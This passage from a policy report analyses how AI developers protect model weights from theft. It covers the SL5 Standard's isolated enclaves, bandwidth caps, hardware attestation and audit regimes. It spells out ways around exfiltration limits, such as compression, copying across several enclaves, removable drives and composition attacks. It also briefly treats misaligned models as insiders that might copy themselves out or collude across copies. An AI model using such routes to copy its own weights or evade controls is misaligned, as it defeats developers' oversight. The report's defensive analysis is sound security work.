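Vetting and monitoring can reveal a great deal about people's private lives. In guidance that the draft reproduces, NIST treats personnel records as especially important because conflicts with colleagues and long-running discontent precede some insider crimes. NIST acknowledges that using these records raises serious privacy concerns and recommends involving lawyers and a senior privacy official. That helps, but the software could still flag an employee as "disgruntled" for complaining about management or the company's approach to safety. A developer could reduce this danger by excluding complaints and whistleblower reports from the data, and by limiting the most intrusive checks to people who can access the weights.

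The files could themselves become a target. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, and officials attributed the theft to China. A foreign intelligence service that stole a developer's Private SF-86 forms would learn which custodians have debts or relatives abroad. The forms therefore need protection comparable to the weights', and the developer should collect no more information than it will use.

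Employment law may also prevent a company from copying the government's methods. Thiergart and colleagues list the feasibility of monitoring in California and Illinois as an open question. California, where several frontier developers are based, regulates background reports and largely bars employers from using arrests that didn't lead to a conviction. It also voids most agreements that stop people from working for competitors, so some restrictions on departing custodians might be unenforceable. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, which secure doors might use. Consent and careful drafting can solve some of these problems, but others might need new laws.

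Discrimination is perhaps the hardest objection, because many AI researchers were born abroad and have family there. Suppose 600 of a developer's 2,000 staff have relatives in countries with hostile intelligence services, and the developer treats all of them as suspects. Even if one of them is the thief, any given suspect has a 0.17% chance of being guilty. The developer would insult 599 innocent people and might lose some of its best researchers. It would also overlook someone like Teixeira, who was American.

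Foreign ties do sometimes matter, because states put pressure on people through their families. The Just Security article recommends risk-based vetting that doesn't exclude foreign staff, and notes that most employees will never need controlled information. Applying the same rules to everyone who can reach the weights, whatever their nationality, would be fairer and probably more effective. Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet settled how to screen people who aren't US citizens to an equivalent standard.

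### AI models as insiders

The draft also counts misaligned or compromised AI models as a distinct insider threat, because they might sabotage research or try to copy themselves out. It does not yet include measures specifically for misaligned models, but Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against states overlap substantially with defences against such models, and that later versions will probably address the threat more directly.

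Vetting doesn't carry over to a model, which has no bank account or criminal record to check. Activity logs, compartments and dual authorisation should still work, but the developer would have to adapt them. For example, two copies of the same model shouldn't count as two approvers, because whatever led one copy to approve a theft would probably lead the other to approve it.

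## Verifying the limits on how weights can leave a data centre

Most of the safeguards described so far work only if someone notices the thief, which means reading the logs, investigating the alerts and searching the right machines. A developer can also try to make theft slow or impossible by building a data centre that limits how fast data can leave, so that a file as large as a frontier model can't be copied out in any useful amount of time. Outsiders could then check how much data can leave the building in a day, which is easier to measure than the alertness of the developer's staff.

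The most detailed public design of this kind is the SL5 Standard, the draft whose personnel tiers appeared in the previous section. It came out in March 2026, and *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists an update on 4 June 2026, but the text is still version 0.1.

### A network within a network

The draft is meant to stop the attackers in RAND's top level. Its main use case is a developer that has almost automated its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that such a developer's models get more and more of their value from internal research rather than from serving customers. This makes isolation more practical, because a model without outside customers doesn't need an internet connection.

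The outer part of the design, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network. It can span several buildings, including city offices, if encrypted links join them and every building meets construction rules adapted from those for US intelligence facilities.

This network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the most important models and the machines that need direct access to them. Each enclave stays within one building, and enclaves have no direct network links to each other. The machines run only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, so researchers can't write and run code there interactively. The developer itself sets the capability thresholds that determine which models need this protection.

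Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps how fast data can leave for the rest of the network. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. The cap is useful because weights are much larger than most of what a model produces. A page of text is a few kilobytes, while a frontier model can take up a terabyte or more. A slow connection can therefore carry many answers each day but only a tiny part of the model.

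Thiergart and colleagues say the cap should prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected", but they don't give a number. They tell developers to calculate one from the size of the model and the attackers they expect, and list the specific thresholds as an open question. The SL5 Task Force's *Prevent Exfiltration* says the June edition doesn't give a number for the control either.

The draft suggests several ways to work within a tight limit on outgoing data. The enclave can remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or combine many results into one before sending them. It can also send out only the plan for an experiment and have a less capable model outside carry it out.

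### How long a copy takes

Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and an intruder inside the enclave copies them out at the maximum permitted speed. The table combines the copying time with the detection model from the section on timing, for an ordinary intruder (5% chance of discovery each day) and a skilled one (0.1%). The speeds are illustrative.

| Outbound limit | Time to copy one terabyte | Ordinary intruder discovered before the copy is complete | Skilled intruder discovered before the copy is complete |
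|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 6% | 0.1% |
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 45% | 1% |
| 0.1 megabytes a second | 116 days | Over 99% | 11% |
| 0.01 megabytes a second | 3.2 years | Over 99% | 69% |

Reducing the limit from 10 megabytes a second to 0.1 makes an ordinary intruder almost certain to fail, even if monitoring does not improve. The skilled intruder would still succeed about nine times in ten. To have a 90% chance of discovering that intruder in time, the developer would need a limit of about five kilobytes a second, at which copying the weights would take more than six years.

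A very low limit can also protect the model even if nobody discovers the theft. A thief who needs three years to copy a model ends up with one that is three years old and probably worth much less. The claim that the cap works against undetected theft seems fair if copying takes longer than the model's useful life, but 116 days is probably shorter than that.

A limit of 0.1 megabytes a second allows roughly 25,000 tokens of text a second, if each token takes four bytes. That is enough for 500 researchers or AI agents each reading 50 tokens a second, but far too little for a public chatbot with millions of users.

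### Ways around the limit

These figures depend on three assumptions, each of which could fail: the data has one exit, the thief doesn't compress the weights, and nobody carries them out of the building.

Developers often store each of a model's numbers in 16 bits. A thief willing to accept a somewhat worse model could round them to four bits, which would shrink the file to a quarter and cut the copying time from 116 days to 29. The chance of discovering the intruder in time would fall to 77% for an ordinary one and 3% for a skilled one. A developer should therefore calculate its limit from the smallest useful version of the model.

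Keeping the model in more places has a similar effect. The draft allows a developer to set up enclaves at several sites, each with its own limit. If ten enclaves held the same model and an intruder controlled all ten, the intruder could take a tenth of the file from each and finish in 12 days. The limit that matters is therefore the combined limit for all the places that hold the model. A data centre's limit also doesn't cover copies kept elsewhere. In May 2025, Thiergart said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

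A one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so physical removal is the fastest way around the limit. The design also makes removable drives part of normal work, because large transfers between enclaves have to use them. Someone has to account for every drive and keep the decryption keys away from the people who carry the drives. Data could also leave by radio, since an advanced model might be able to send a message by varying its hardware's electromagnetic emissions. The draft requires the enclave machines that process these models to be in racks with enough shielding to cut a signal's power to one ten-billionth across a wide range of frequencies.

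The limit does help to expose a thief who uses all of the outbound capacity. If the developer's own work normally fills most of that capacity, the theft will bring the work to a halt, and somebody should notice. With a limit of 0.1 megabytes a second, a thief who hides in 1% of the traffic would need more than 30 years to copy the weights.

These limits do not protect research know-how. Thiergart pointed out that an algorithmic secret can be just a couple of lines of code. Even a ten-kilobyte file would pass through the restricted outbound connection in a tenth of a second. RAND gave such secrets a separate framework with five security levels and 44 attack vectors.

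### One inspection or constant measurement

The parts of this design need different kinds of verification.

| Property | Main way to verify it | When to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Walls, doors and shielding | Inspection | After building work |
| No cables to outside networks | Inspection | After any change to the wiring, and at unannounced times |
| The maximum outbound speed | A test with a large dummy file | After any change to the limiter |
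| The amount of data actually leaving | Continuous measurement | Always |
| The software running on each chip | Continuous measurement, through attestation | Always |
| No hidden changes to the chips before delivery | Neither gives much confidence | At delivery and periodically |

A point-in-time assessment suits a building's construction, because a wall that was solid in March is very likely to be solid in June. Wiring can change more easily, since a technician could add a cable in an hour. An inspector who finds no outside connection has good evidence that there was none that day, and reasonable evidence that there was none on later days if seals, cameras and records of work would reveal a change.

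Outbound traffic can change from one second to the next, so verifying a limit on it requires continuous measurement. An overseer could attach its own meter to the exit and count the bytes without reading them. A limit of 0.1 megabytes a second allows about 8.6 gigabytes to leave in a day, so if the meter recorded 20 gigabytes, either the limiter would have failed or someone would have bypassed it. The meter's readings would be much stronger evidence than a FedRAMP provider's monthly report, because the overseer would collect them directly.

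A meter on one cable can't detect traffic on another, so its readings are useful only if an inspection has established that the metered cable is the only way out. That finding no longer holds if someone later adds a cable. A regime that relied on metering or inspection alone would therefore leave a gap.

The size of the enclave affects how well anyone can inspect it. Thiergart argues that SL5 requires a radical reduction in complexity, because every additional component gives attackers something else to exploit. Simplicity would also help inspectors, who could trace every cable in a small room but could hardly do so on a large campus. The draft leaves open whether an enclave should be isolated at the level of a rack, a room or a building.

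US guidance supports checking security controls again after an incident. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent goes beyond its permitted scope. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies tell developers to route any necessary network access through a monitored gateway and to watch closely for ways of copying weights. Before restarting agents after an incident, developers should confirm that their monitors, logs, lists of permitted connections and shutdown mechanisms work.

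The supply chain is the hardest part to verify. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who modifies a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other safeguard. They recommend X-rays, electrical tests and analysis of materials, and ask developers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. If an attacker has altered ten chips in a delivery of 100,000, inspectors who examine 100 at random have a 1% chance of picking at least one altered chip. Examining 10,000 raises the chance to 65%, but inspectors still have to recognise the alteration.

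Using different suppliers can reduce the danger. For links between buildings, the draft requires at least two encryption devices in series, from different companies. If each device had a 1% chance of containing a backdoor that the attacker could use, and the chances were independent, the chance that both had one would be 1 in 10,000. The draft applies this rule only to encryption devices, but using two speed limiters from different companies would make sense for the same reason.

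Knowing more about where parts come from would also help. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes that the US Commerce Department map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage companies from buying components from China. Inspectors could use such a map to decide where to concentrate their effort, though it wouldn't show that a particular chip hadn't been compromised.

It also matters who inspects a facility. The draft currently lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve it. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this offers meaningful assurance compared with government approval. The LOGZONE case gives good reason to doubt that company approval would satisfy a customer, let alone a foreign government.

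Many developers also rent space and machines from other companies. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, published in July 2026, examines threats and security gaps in AI data centres. It treats security in shared facilities as the joint responsibility of the operator, the tenant and the model's owner, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, but gives most attention to what the operator should do. An overseer allowed to inspect only the developer could find that another company controls the doors and cables.

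### How hardware attestation works

Hardware attestation is a signed report from a chip about its identity and the software it runs. The SL5 Standard requires it for the AI accelerators in an enclave, which are the specialised chips that run the model. A typical exchange works like this:

1. While making the chip, the manufacturer embeds a secret key in it and vouches for the matching public key.
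2. Whenever the chip starts, it computes a short digital fingerprint of its firmware, the basic software that controls it.
3. A verifier, which could be a server that guards the key to the encrypted weights, sends the chip a new random number. This prevents an intruder from reusing an old answer.
4. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number with its secret key.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved firmware. If everything matches, it releases the key and the chip can decrypt the weights.

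The signature proves that something with the chip's secret key answered this request and reported this fingerprint. If the key has never left the chip and the chip measures its firmware correctly, the verifier can conclude that the approved firmware started.

A verifier can't conclude from the fingerprint that the firmware has no flaws. The fingerprint is also taken when the chip starts, so a second request an hour later could return the same one even if an intruder had taken control in the meantime. Thiergart and colleagues call for continuous attestation, with logs that reveal tampering. This should catch a chip that has restarted with different software, but is much less certain to catch an attack on software that is already running.

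Attestation also covers only the chips that the verifier asks about. A developer could attest 50,000 chips and leave another 2,000 off the list, as happened with the forgotten second cluster in the earlier example. An overseer would need to compare the list with purchase records and what inspectors find in the building.

Despite these limits, an overseer could check attestation results without relying on the developer's account, which isn't true of most compliance evidence. It could send the random numbers itself and check the answers against the manufacturer's public keys. Somebody would still need to study each approved version of the firmware, because a fingerprint can't show whether the software behind it is safe.

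### Where today's chips fall short

Under the draft, accelerators should protect the weights even if an intruder controls the host, the ordinary computer that feeds data to the accelerator. The weights should arrive encrypted, and the accelerator should decrypt them only after it has blocked the host from reading its memory. Data passing between accelerators should also be encrypted, and the chip should resist being physically opened.

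Thiergart and colleagues find that current commercial chips don't fully meet these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area in the host's processor, although the accelerator should control them itself. An attacker who broke into that area could undermine both protections. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist, which is a serious omission for a developer worried about bribed technicians. This assessment dates from March 2026, and newer chips may have closed some gaps.

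The draft also describes "composition attacks", which combine validly signed operations to get around the rule that only signed code may run. Suppose the developer has approved one operation that copies a block of memory and another that sends a block of results to the host, both harmless in normal use. An intruder who controls the host could use the first to copy part of the weights and the second to send that copy to the host, and repeat this until the whole model had left the accelerator.

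Thiergart and colleagues consider two remedies promising. A research design called Ascend-CC makes the accelerator's firmware check that operations run in an approved order. Developers could also combine many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these can't leak data, alone or in sequence. The second remedy doesn't require new chips, but it could complicate the developer's software. In either case, the outbound limit would still slow the theft, because data that reaches the host has to get out of the enclave.

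Developers can't fix the remaining hardware problems quickly, because security features take years to develop and have to be part of a chip's design before manufacturing starts. The June edition from the SL5 Task Force still lists as open questions whether suitable accelerators will be available in time and whether checks on the order of operations can work for training and other normal uses.

### What Anthropic has deployed

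Anthropic introduced limits on the speed of outbound data in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the limits "preliminary" and more experimental than its other new controls. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult. It doesn't appear to have claimed that they were already that low, and it didn't publish a figure.

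To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which immediately made it better at detecting unusual traffic. It said it might eventually have to move its weights to isolated networks, as the SL5 Standard proposes.

Anthropic did not design these protections to stop the attackers in the SL5 Standard. It excluded state programmes that target the company specifically and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have access to the systems that process weights or can request that access. Anthropic (2023) first published the underlying policy in September of that year and has revised it repeatedly. Until May 2025, the policy excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The limits might still slow down an excluded attacker, but Anthropic's statement that it met its own standard is little evidence that they would.

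Outside auditors reviewed an initial design of the new controls and suggested improvements, and Anthropic hires penetration testers to simulate attacks. It also holds several general security certificates that required audits. But a design review can't show how fast data can actually leave. Anthropic also said it was still reducing the number of "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, and an exception to the outbound limit could give a thief a way around it.

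Anthropic requires the other companies that host its models to have equivalent security. Its published examples include multifactor authentication, audit logs and penetration testing, but not outbound limits. The list may be incomplete, so these partners may still have such limits. An outside measurement would therefore have to cover their data centres too.

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has provided for public reports on the risks of its models. An April revision allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of those reports. Such a review could examine the limits on outbound data, but reading a report about a limiter provides much weaker evidence than trying to send a large file through it. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published outside measurement of how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems.

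It is also unclear how many other developers have similar limits. OpenAI's security chief and a deputy security chief at Anthropic contributed to the SL5 Standard, but that isn't evidence that either company has built what it describes, and according to the acknowledgements, contributors don't necessarily endorse it. Anthropic also published a paper on "confidential inference" with the security company Irregular, setting out principles for keeping weights encrypted while a model serves users, but this isn't evidence that Anthropic has implemented them. Irregular notes that RAND strongly recommends this kind of technology at SL4 and SL5 where it is available.

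### What the design costs developers

The strictest rules would slow research considerably. A researcher who studies a model's internals may want to run a piece of code, look at the result and change the code a minute later. In an enclave, each version would need testing and a signature before it could run. If approval took four hours, someone who now tries ten versions a day could try about two.

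The draft tries to limit this burden by allowing unreviewed experiments in the wider SL5 Network, on confined machines that can't reach the weights. Work that needs direct access to the weights wouldn't benefit. Code and training data from outside would also be held in a separate area for screening. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably detect malicious data prepared by a sophisticated attacker.

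Thiergart, who works closely with developers, has described several of the industry's objections. She said that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs", and that moving engineers to remote data centres would be extremely hard because they don't want to live in the desert. The draft therefore allows offices in places such as San Francisco, but it generally forbids windows, phones and video calls there, and the rules on escorts and two-person presence still apply. The developer would have to put many researchers in the top personnel tier or use a lot of staff as escorts.

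Training one model across several sites may be impossible under these rules. The sites have to exchange updates that can be about as large as the model, often many times an hour. At 0.1 megabytes a second, a one-terabyte update would take 116 days. Sending one a day would need a limit of almost 12 megabytes a second, which would also let a thief copy the model in a day. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, training in which couriers carry updates between sites once a day. The group is also looking for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be secure enough against attack by a state.

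The task force doesn't expect developers to accept all of this now. It wants them to start on the buildings and chips that take years, so that by 2028 or 2029 they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Lower levels of protection are much quicker to reach. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls that a developer could feasibly introduce in six to 12 months to protect against organised criminals and insiders.

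Serving customers is a further problem, and in 2025 Thiergart asked whether a developer could continue to do so at all under SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives a partial answer, with a design for data centres that only run trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, devices that physically let data pass in only one direction. Designers would also use mathematical proofs to check the most important components.

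RAND believes developers could build such a facility today with proven technology, but recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes. Because the software would be fixed and outside connections limited, RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency services and pilot projects rather than general use. A facility that rarely changes would also be easier to verify, because an inspection would stay valid for longer.

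## Verification in laws and proposals for AI developers

An overseer can measure how fast data leaves a data centre only if a law or contract gives the overseer access. CMMC and FedRAMP give outsiders some access, but neither was designed to protect AI models.

### Which copies of a model a certificate covers

CMMC would normally cover a model's weights only if the developer trained the model for the Pentagon or stored the weights on a server that held defence information. FedRAMP protects federal customers' data. If a developer runs its own certified service, the controls also protect the copy of the weights on the certified machines. But agencies can also use models through another company's certified cloud. In RAND's 2025 study of how to govern AI security, Mitch and colleagues point out that this lets developers serve the government without applying the full set of controls to their internal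 development environments.

Suppose a developer keeps the same model on a training cluster, on a research cluster, in its public service and in a cloud certified for government use. FedRAMP covers only the copy in the certified cloud. Since the copies are identical, a thief would target the least protected one. To protect the model, a regime has to cover every place where the developer or its partners keep the weights.

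### What RAND learned from other industries

To find out how such a regime might work, Mitch and colleagues studied American rules for chemical plants, electricity, nuclear power, health records, payment cards, classified contracts, defence suppliers and cloud services. (They count seven case studies, but their table lists eight.) They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025.

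They concluded that self-attestation alone is not enough, partly because of the Pentagon's experience before CMMC and the US health department's experience with HIPAA, the health privacy law. In HIPAA's early years, the department relied mainly on organisations' own assessments. When it began proactively auditing a sample of organisations, it found widespread noncompliance, and many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records.

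Outside checks also fail if the overseer is too weak. HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, but the number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while incidents and complaints rose. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants. Its legal authority over those plants expired in 2023, so it can no longer enforce the rules.

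The electricity industry's experience is a warning for voluntary schemes. For years, an industry body set reliability standards that it had no power to enforce, and some companies didn't fully follow them. The body asked for legislation, and in 2005 Congress gave it the power to impose penalties.

Given this evidence, AI developers' own statements seem unlikely to be enough. But the evidence is mostly about whether organisations follow rules rather than whether following them prevents theft. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data to say which regimes produce the best security. They also interviewed relatively few current employees of AI developers.

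### RAND's three regimes and a fourth option

Mitch and colleagues sketched three regimes for AI developers. Congress would create the first by law, the White House budget office would create the second through federal purchasing rules, and the industry would run the third itself.

| | Mandatory standards | Authorisation for federal use | Industry certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | All developers of high-risk models | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Developers that volunteer |
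| Who checks | A new institute in the Commerce Department, with government penetration testers | An accredited assessor chosen by the developer | An accredited outside auditor |
| Audits | Regular audits and site inspections, more often for riskier models | Periodic audits; authorisation might last two years | Periodic audits |
| Evidence between audits | Scan results, incident reports, quarterly risk reports | Scans and incident reports | Scans and incident reports |
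| Strongest sanction | Large fines or a halt to training | Loss of federal business | Loss of the certificate, with public notice |

The overseer would learn much more under the mandatory regime than under the other two. Its inspectors could visit sites, interview staff and executives, and compare the developer's security plan with what people actually do. The National Security Agency (NSA) or CISA could supply the penetration testers.

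The quarterly reports would also cover intrusion attempts, unusual activity and the time the developer took to detect and respond to incidents. This information is more useful than a list of missing patches because it helps show whether the developer can notice an attacker. But a developer can only report detection times for the intrusions it has found, so its figures would look better if it missed the most skilled intruders altogether. An overseer could check the figures against the penetration tests, because the testers know when they got in.

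Fines for the most serious violations would start at $10 million and grow by perhaps $5 million for each day the problem continued, up to a cap of perhaps 2% of annual revenue. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would reach the $400 million cap after 78 days. A fine of that size or an order to stop training might change a company's decisions.

Under RAND's fourth option, developers would regulate themselves, and the government would help develop standards, share intelligence about attackers, and give developers more access to its penetration testers and personnel vetting. This could make weights safer, particularly since companies can't vet their own staff as thoroughly as the government can. But no outsider would have to verify the developers' security. The help would be just as useful under a mandatory regime, so governments could do both.

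The next table gives RAND's ratings. RAND rated how well each option minimises the burden on industry, but the last column shows this as the size of the burden.

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
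| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and elsewhere in the study RAND calls the burden of industry certification "moderate". They depend heavily on how many developers each regime would cover. The strictest tier of the federal-use scheme, for models that handle Secret and Top Secret data, would require the equivalent of SL5. The mandatory regime would generally aim for SL3 and SL4, but it gets the higher rating because a developer couldn't avoid it by declining government work.

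Industry certification draws on developers' knowledge of their own systems, and developers may take rules more seriously if they helped to write them. RAND worries that government rules could encourage a checklist mentality. But the public would bear much of the harm from a stolen model, so developers have too little reason to set a standard that could stop a state from stealing one. A mandatory regime seems the better choice for weights, with developers closely involved in writing its technical requirements.

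In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed reaching such a regime in steps. Developers would first tell the government how they protect their weights. The requirements would then become stricter and more formal, and inspectors might eventually visit data centres. Governments could allow only companies that accepted oversight to accumulate the chips needed to train frontier models, which would be a stronger incentive than most fines. The proposal built partly on a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the sequence still makes sense without it.

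### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois became the first American state to mandate independent safety audits of frontier AI models when its governor signed SB 315 in early July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York also require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but the law firm Akerman notes that neither state has a clear way to verify that developers follow them.

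The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until 1 January 2028. The framework must describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". However, the Act's duty to report incidents has the same injury condition as California's.

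Every year, an independent auditor must examine whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency requirements. The developer must follow its framework as well as publish it, so the auditor should look at what staff do as well as documents. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, explain any material deviations and sign the report.

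This is a real improvement on self-attestation, but it has several weaknesses as a check on weight security:

- **The developer sets its own standard.** Suppose one developer promises defences against state attackers and narrowly falls short, while another promises only to log access to its weights and does so. The second would get the better audit report even though its weights are easier to steal.
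- **The law guarantees access to "materials".** The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but the law doesn't expressly provide for testing the network or entering a data centre.
- **The auditor needs expertise in the wrong field.** The firm must have experience of working with experts in the safety of frontier models. The law doesn't require experience of defending networks against foreign intelligence services.
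- **State officials may not see the important details.** The developer can redact the report to protect its cybersecurity, even in the copy it gives the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

The word "unreleased" is also ambiguous. It probably covers any weights the developer hasn't published, including those of a model that customers use over the internet. But a developer could argue that it covers only models not yet on the market, which would exclude some of the developer's most valuable weights. The state should clarify this before the first audits.

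The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). These penalties are far smaller than the fines in RAND's mandatory regime.

A federal rule could eventually replace the Illinois requirements. Illinois allows developers to comply with a designated federal law or guidance document instead, but only if that law or document requires substantially equivalent independent audits.

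### California's proposals and the EU's powers

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would have helped developers defend themselves against lawsuits. Each body would have proposed its own way of dealing with risks, including cybersecurity and the exfiltration of models, so the frequency and depth of checks would have depended on the body. The bodies would also have had a reason to be lenient if they competed for developers' business, although the attorney general could have withdrawn their designation.

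As introduced, AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. This could have discouraged careless audits, but it wouldn't have required anyone to audit weight security. Neither bill had led to an equivalent of the Illinois audit by July 2026, when Latham & Watkins wrote that California and New York had none.

The EU has stronger powers under its AI Act. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, a requirement that clearly covers the weights. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, for example when the information it has received is insufficient. It can request access through the model's programming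 interface or other technical means, including source code.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act sets no regular schedule for evaluations, and neither article mentions visiting a data centre. Querying a model through its interface shows what it can do but reveals almost nothing about who could steal its weights. To verify weight security, the Commission would need to use its power to demand information and, without deeper technical access, would still depend on the developer's records.

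### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The clauses in the article don't mention the theft of weights, and the ones on cybersecurity mainly concern what a model might do to other people's systems. A company could fulfil these commitments without showing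 the auditor how it protects its weights.

The accord also doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to develop standards, which could still cover weight security. The accord's text says that it "may make sense" to put the commitments into law as the technology develops.

Embedded evaluators could look more closely. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding third-party evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this.

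An evaluator who works inside a company every week can notice things that an annual auditor would miss, such as a new cluster that is not connected to the logging system. But evaluators usually study how models behave, which requires access to the models rather than to door records and network logs. To help verify weight security, they would need to see the list of every copy of the weights, the record of exports and the measurements of outbound data. They would also need permission to report a serious problem to the government without asking the company first. A voluntary pledge is a weak basis for such an arrangement, since the company can change its terms or end it.

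| Measure | Does it cover weight security? | How often | Who checks | Access | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for unreleased weights | Every year | Independent auditor hired by the developer | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Potentially | Up to the certifying body | Private certifying body | Up to the certifying body | Proposal from 2025 |
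| California AB 1405, as introduced | Not directly | No schedule | The state would register auditors | None to developers' systems | Proposal from 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Yes, through its cybersecurity duty | When the Commission decides | Commission or appointed experts | Documents, the model, possibly source code | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| White House accord | Not mentioned in its four commitments | No schedule | Outside auditor or evaluator | Not specified | Voluntary |
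| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the terms | Potentially all the time | Third parties working inside the company | Depends on the terms | Voluntary pledges |

### Are there few enough developers for resident inspectors?

Belfield estimates that international governance of frontier AI could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. That is few enough for permanent inspectors, which the US nuclear regulator already has at power plants. The Pentagon could hardly station an inspector at each of some 80,000 contractors.

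If ten developers each had six important sites, stationing five resident inspectors at each site would take 300 people, fewer than half the number of certified CMMC assessors at the end of 2025. At $300,000 a year per inspector, the total would be $90 million a year, or $9 million per developer. Developers could pay for this themselves. Before enactment, the text of Illinois's SB 315 divided the cost of administering the law among the large developers.

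The number of models that need protection may grow quickly. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above the law's computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful today. Many of these models will presumably come from the same few companies, so the number of inspectors needn't grow as fast. A regulator could also raise the threshold over time and keep resident inspectors only for the most capable models.

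Inspectors who spend years at one company may become too friendly with its staff. Rotating them every few years would help, but each rotation would remove people who know the site well. Permanent inspectors also might not find a skilled intruder. They would be most useful for noticing changes that make earlier checks out of date, such as a new cable, another copy of the weights or an exception to the limit on outbound data.

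The case for resident inspectors is strong despite these problems. CMMC's three-year interval makes sense mainly because there are so many contractors, and nothing about protecting weights makes it right for AI developers.

### When the developer pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a developer's fees has the same reason to be lenient that a CMMC assessor has. Illinois addresses the most obvious conflicts by banning financial interests between auditor and developer and payments that depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the following year.

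The small number of developers makes this worse. If an audit firm has five frontier developers as clients and each pays about the same, losing one would cut its income from this work by 20%. A firm that audits hundreds of ordinary companies can more easily afford to lose one.

Defenders of private auditing could fairly reply that developers need to choose people they trust with their secrets, and that government inspectors have conflicts of interest too, because politicians may press them to go easy on an important industry or the inspectors may hope to work for it later. They could also fairly argue that an auditor's reputation is worth more than any single fee. But reputation is a weak safeguard when thefts may stay secret for years, because nobody will blame an auditor for missing a theft that nobody has discovered.

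A regulator could keep private auditors but choose one for each developer from an approved list, pay them from a fund to which all developers contribute, and replace them after a fixed term. Developers could object to an auditor who had a conflict of interest, but not to one they merely expected to be strict. This would remove most of the auditors' incentive to be lenient without requiring the government to employ every expert.

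### Clearances, intelligence and skill

Even a fully independent overseer may not know what to look for. Governments may classify what they know about how foreign intelligence services steal from companies, and a private auditor or state official without a clearance couldn't see it. Mitch and colleagues also worry that the government may lack the expertise to regulate AI systems that change so quickly. Belfield thinks companies may themselves need help from intelligence and security agencies to reach SL4 and SL5.

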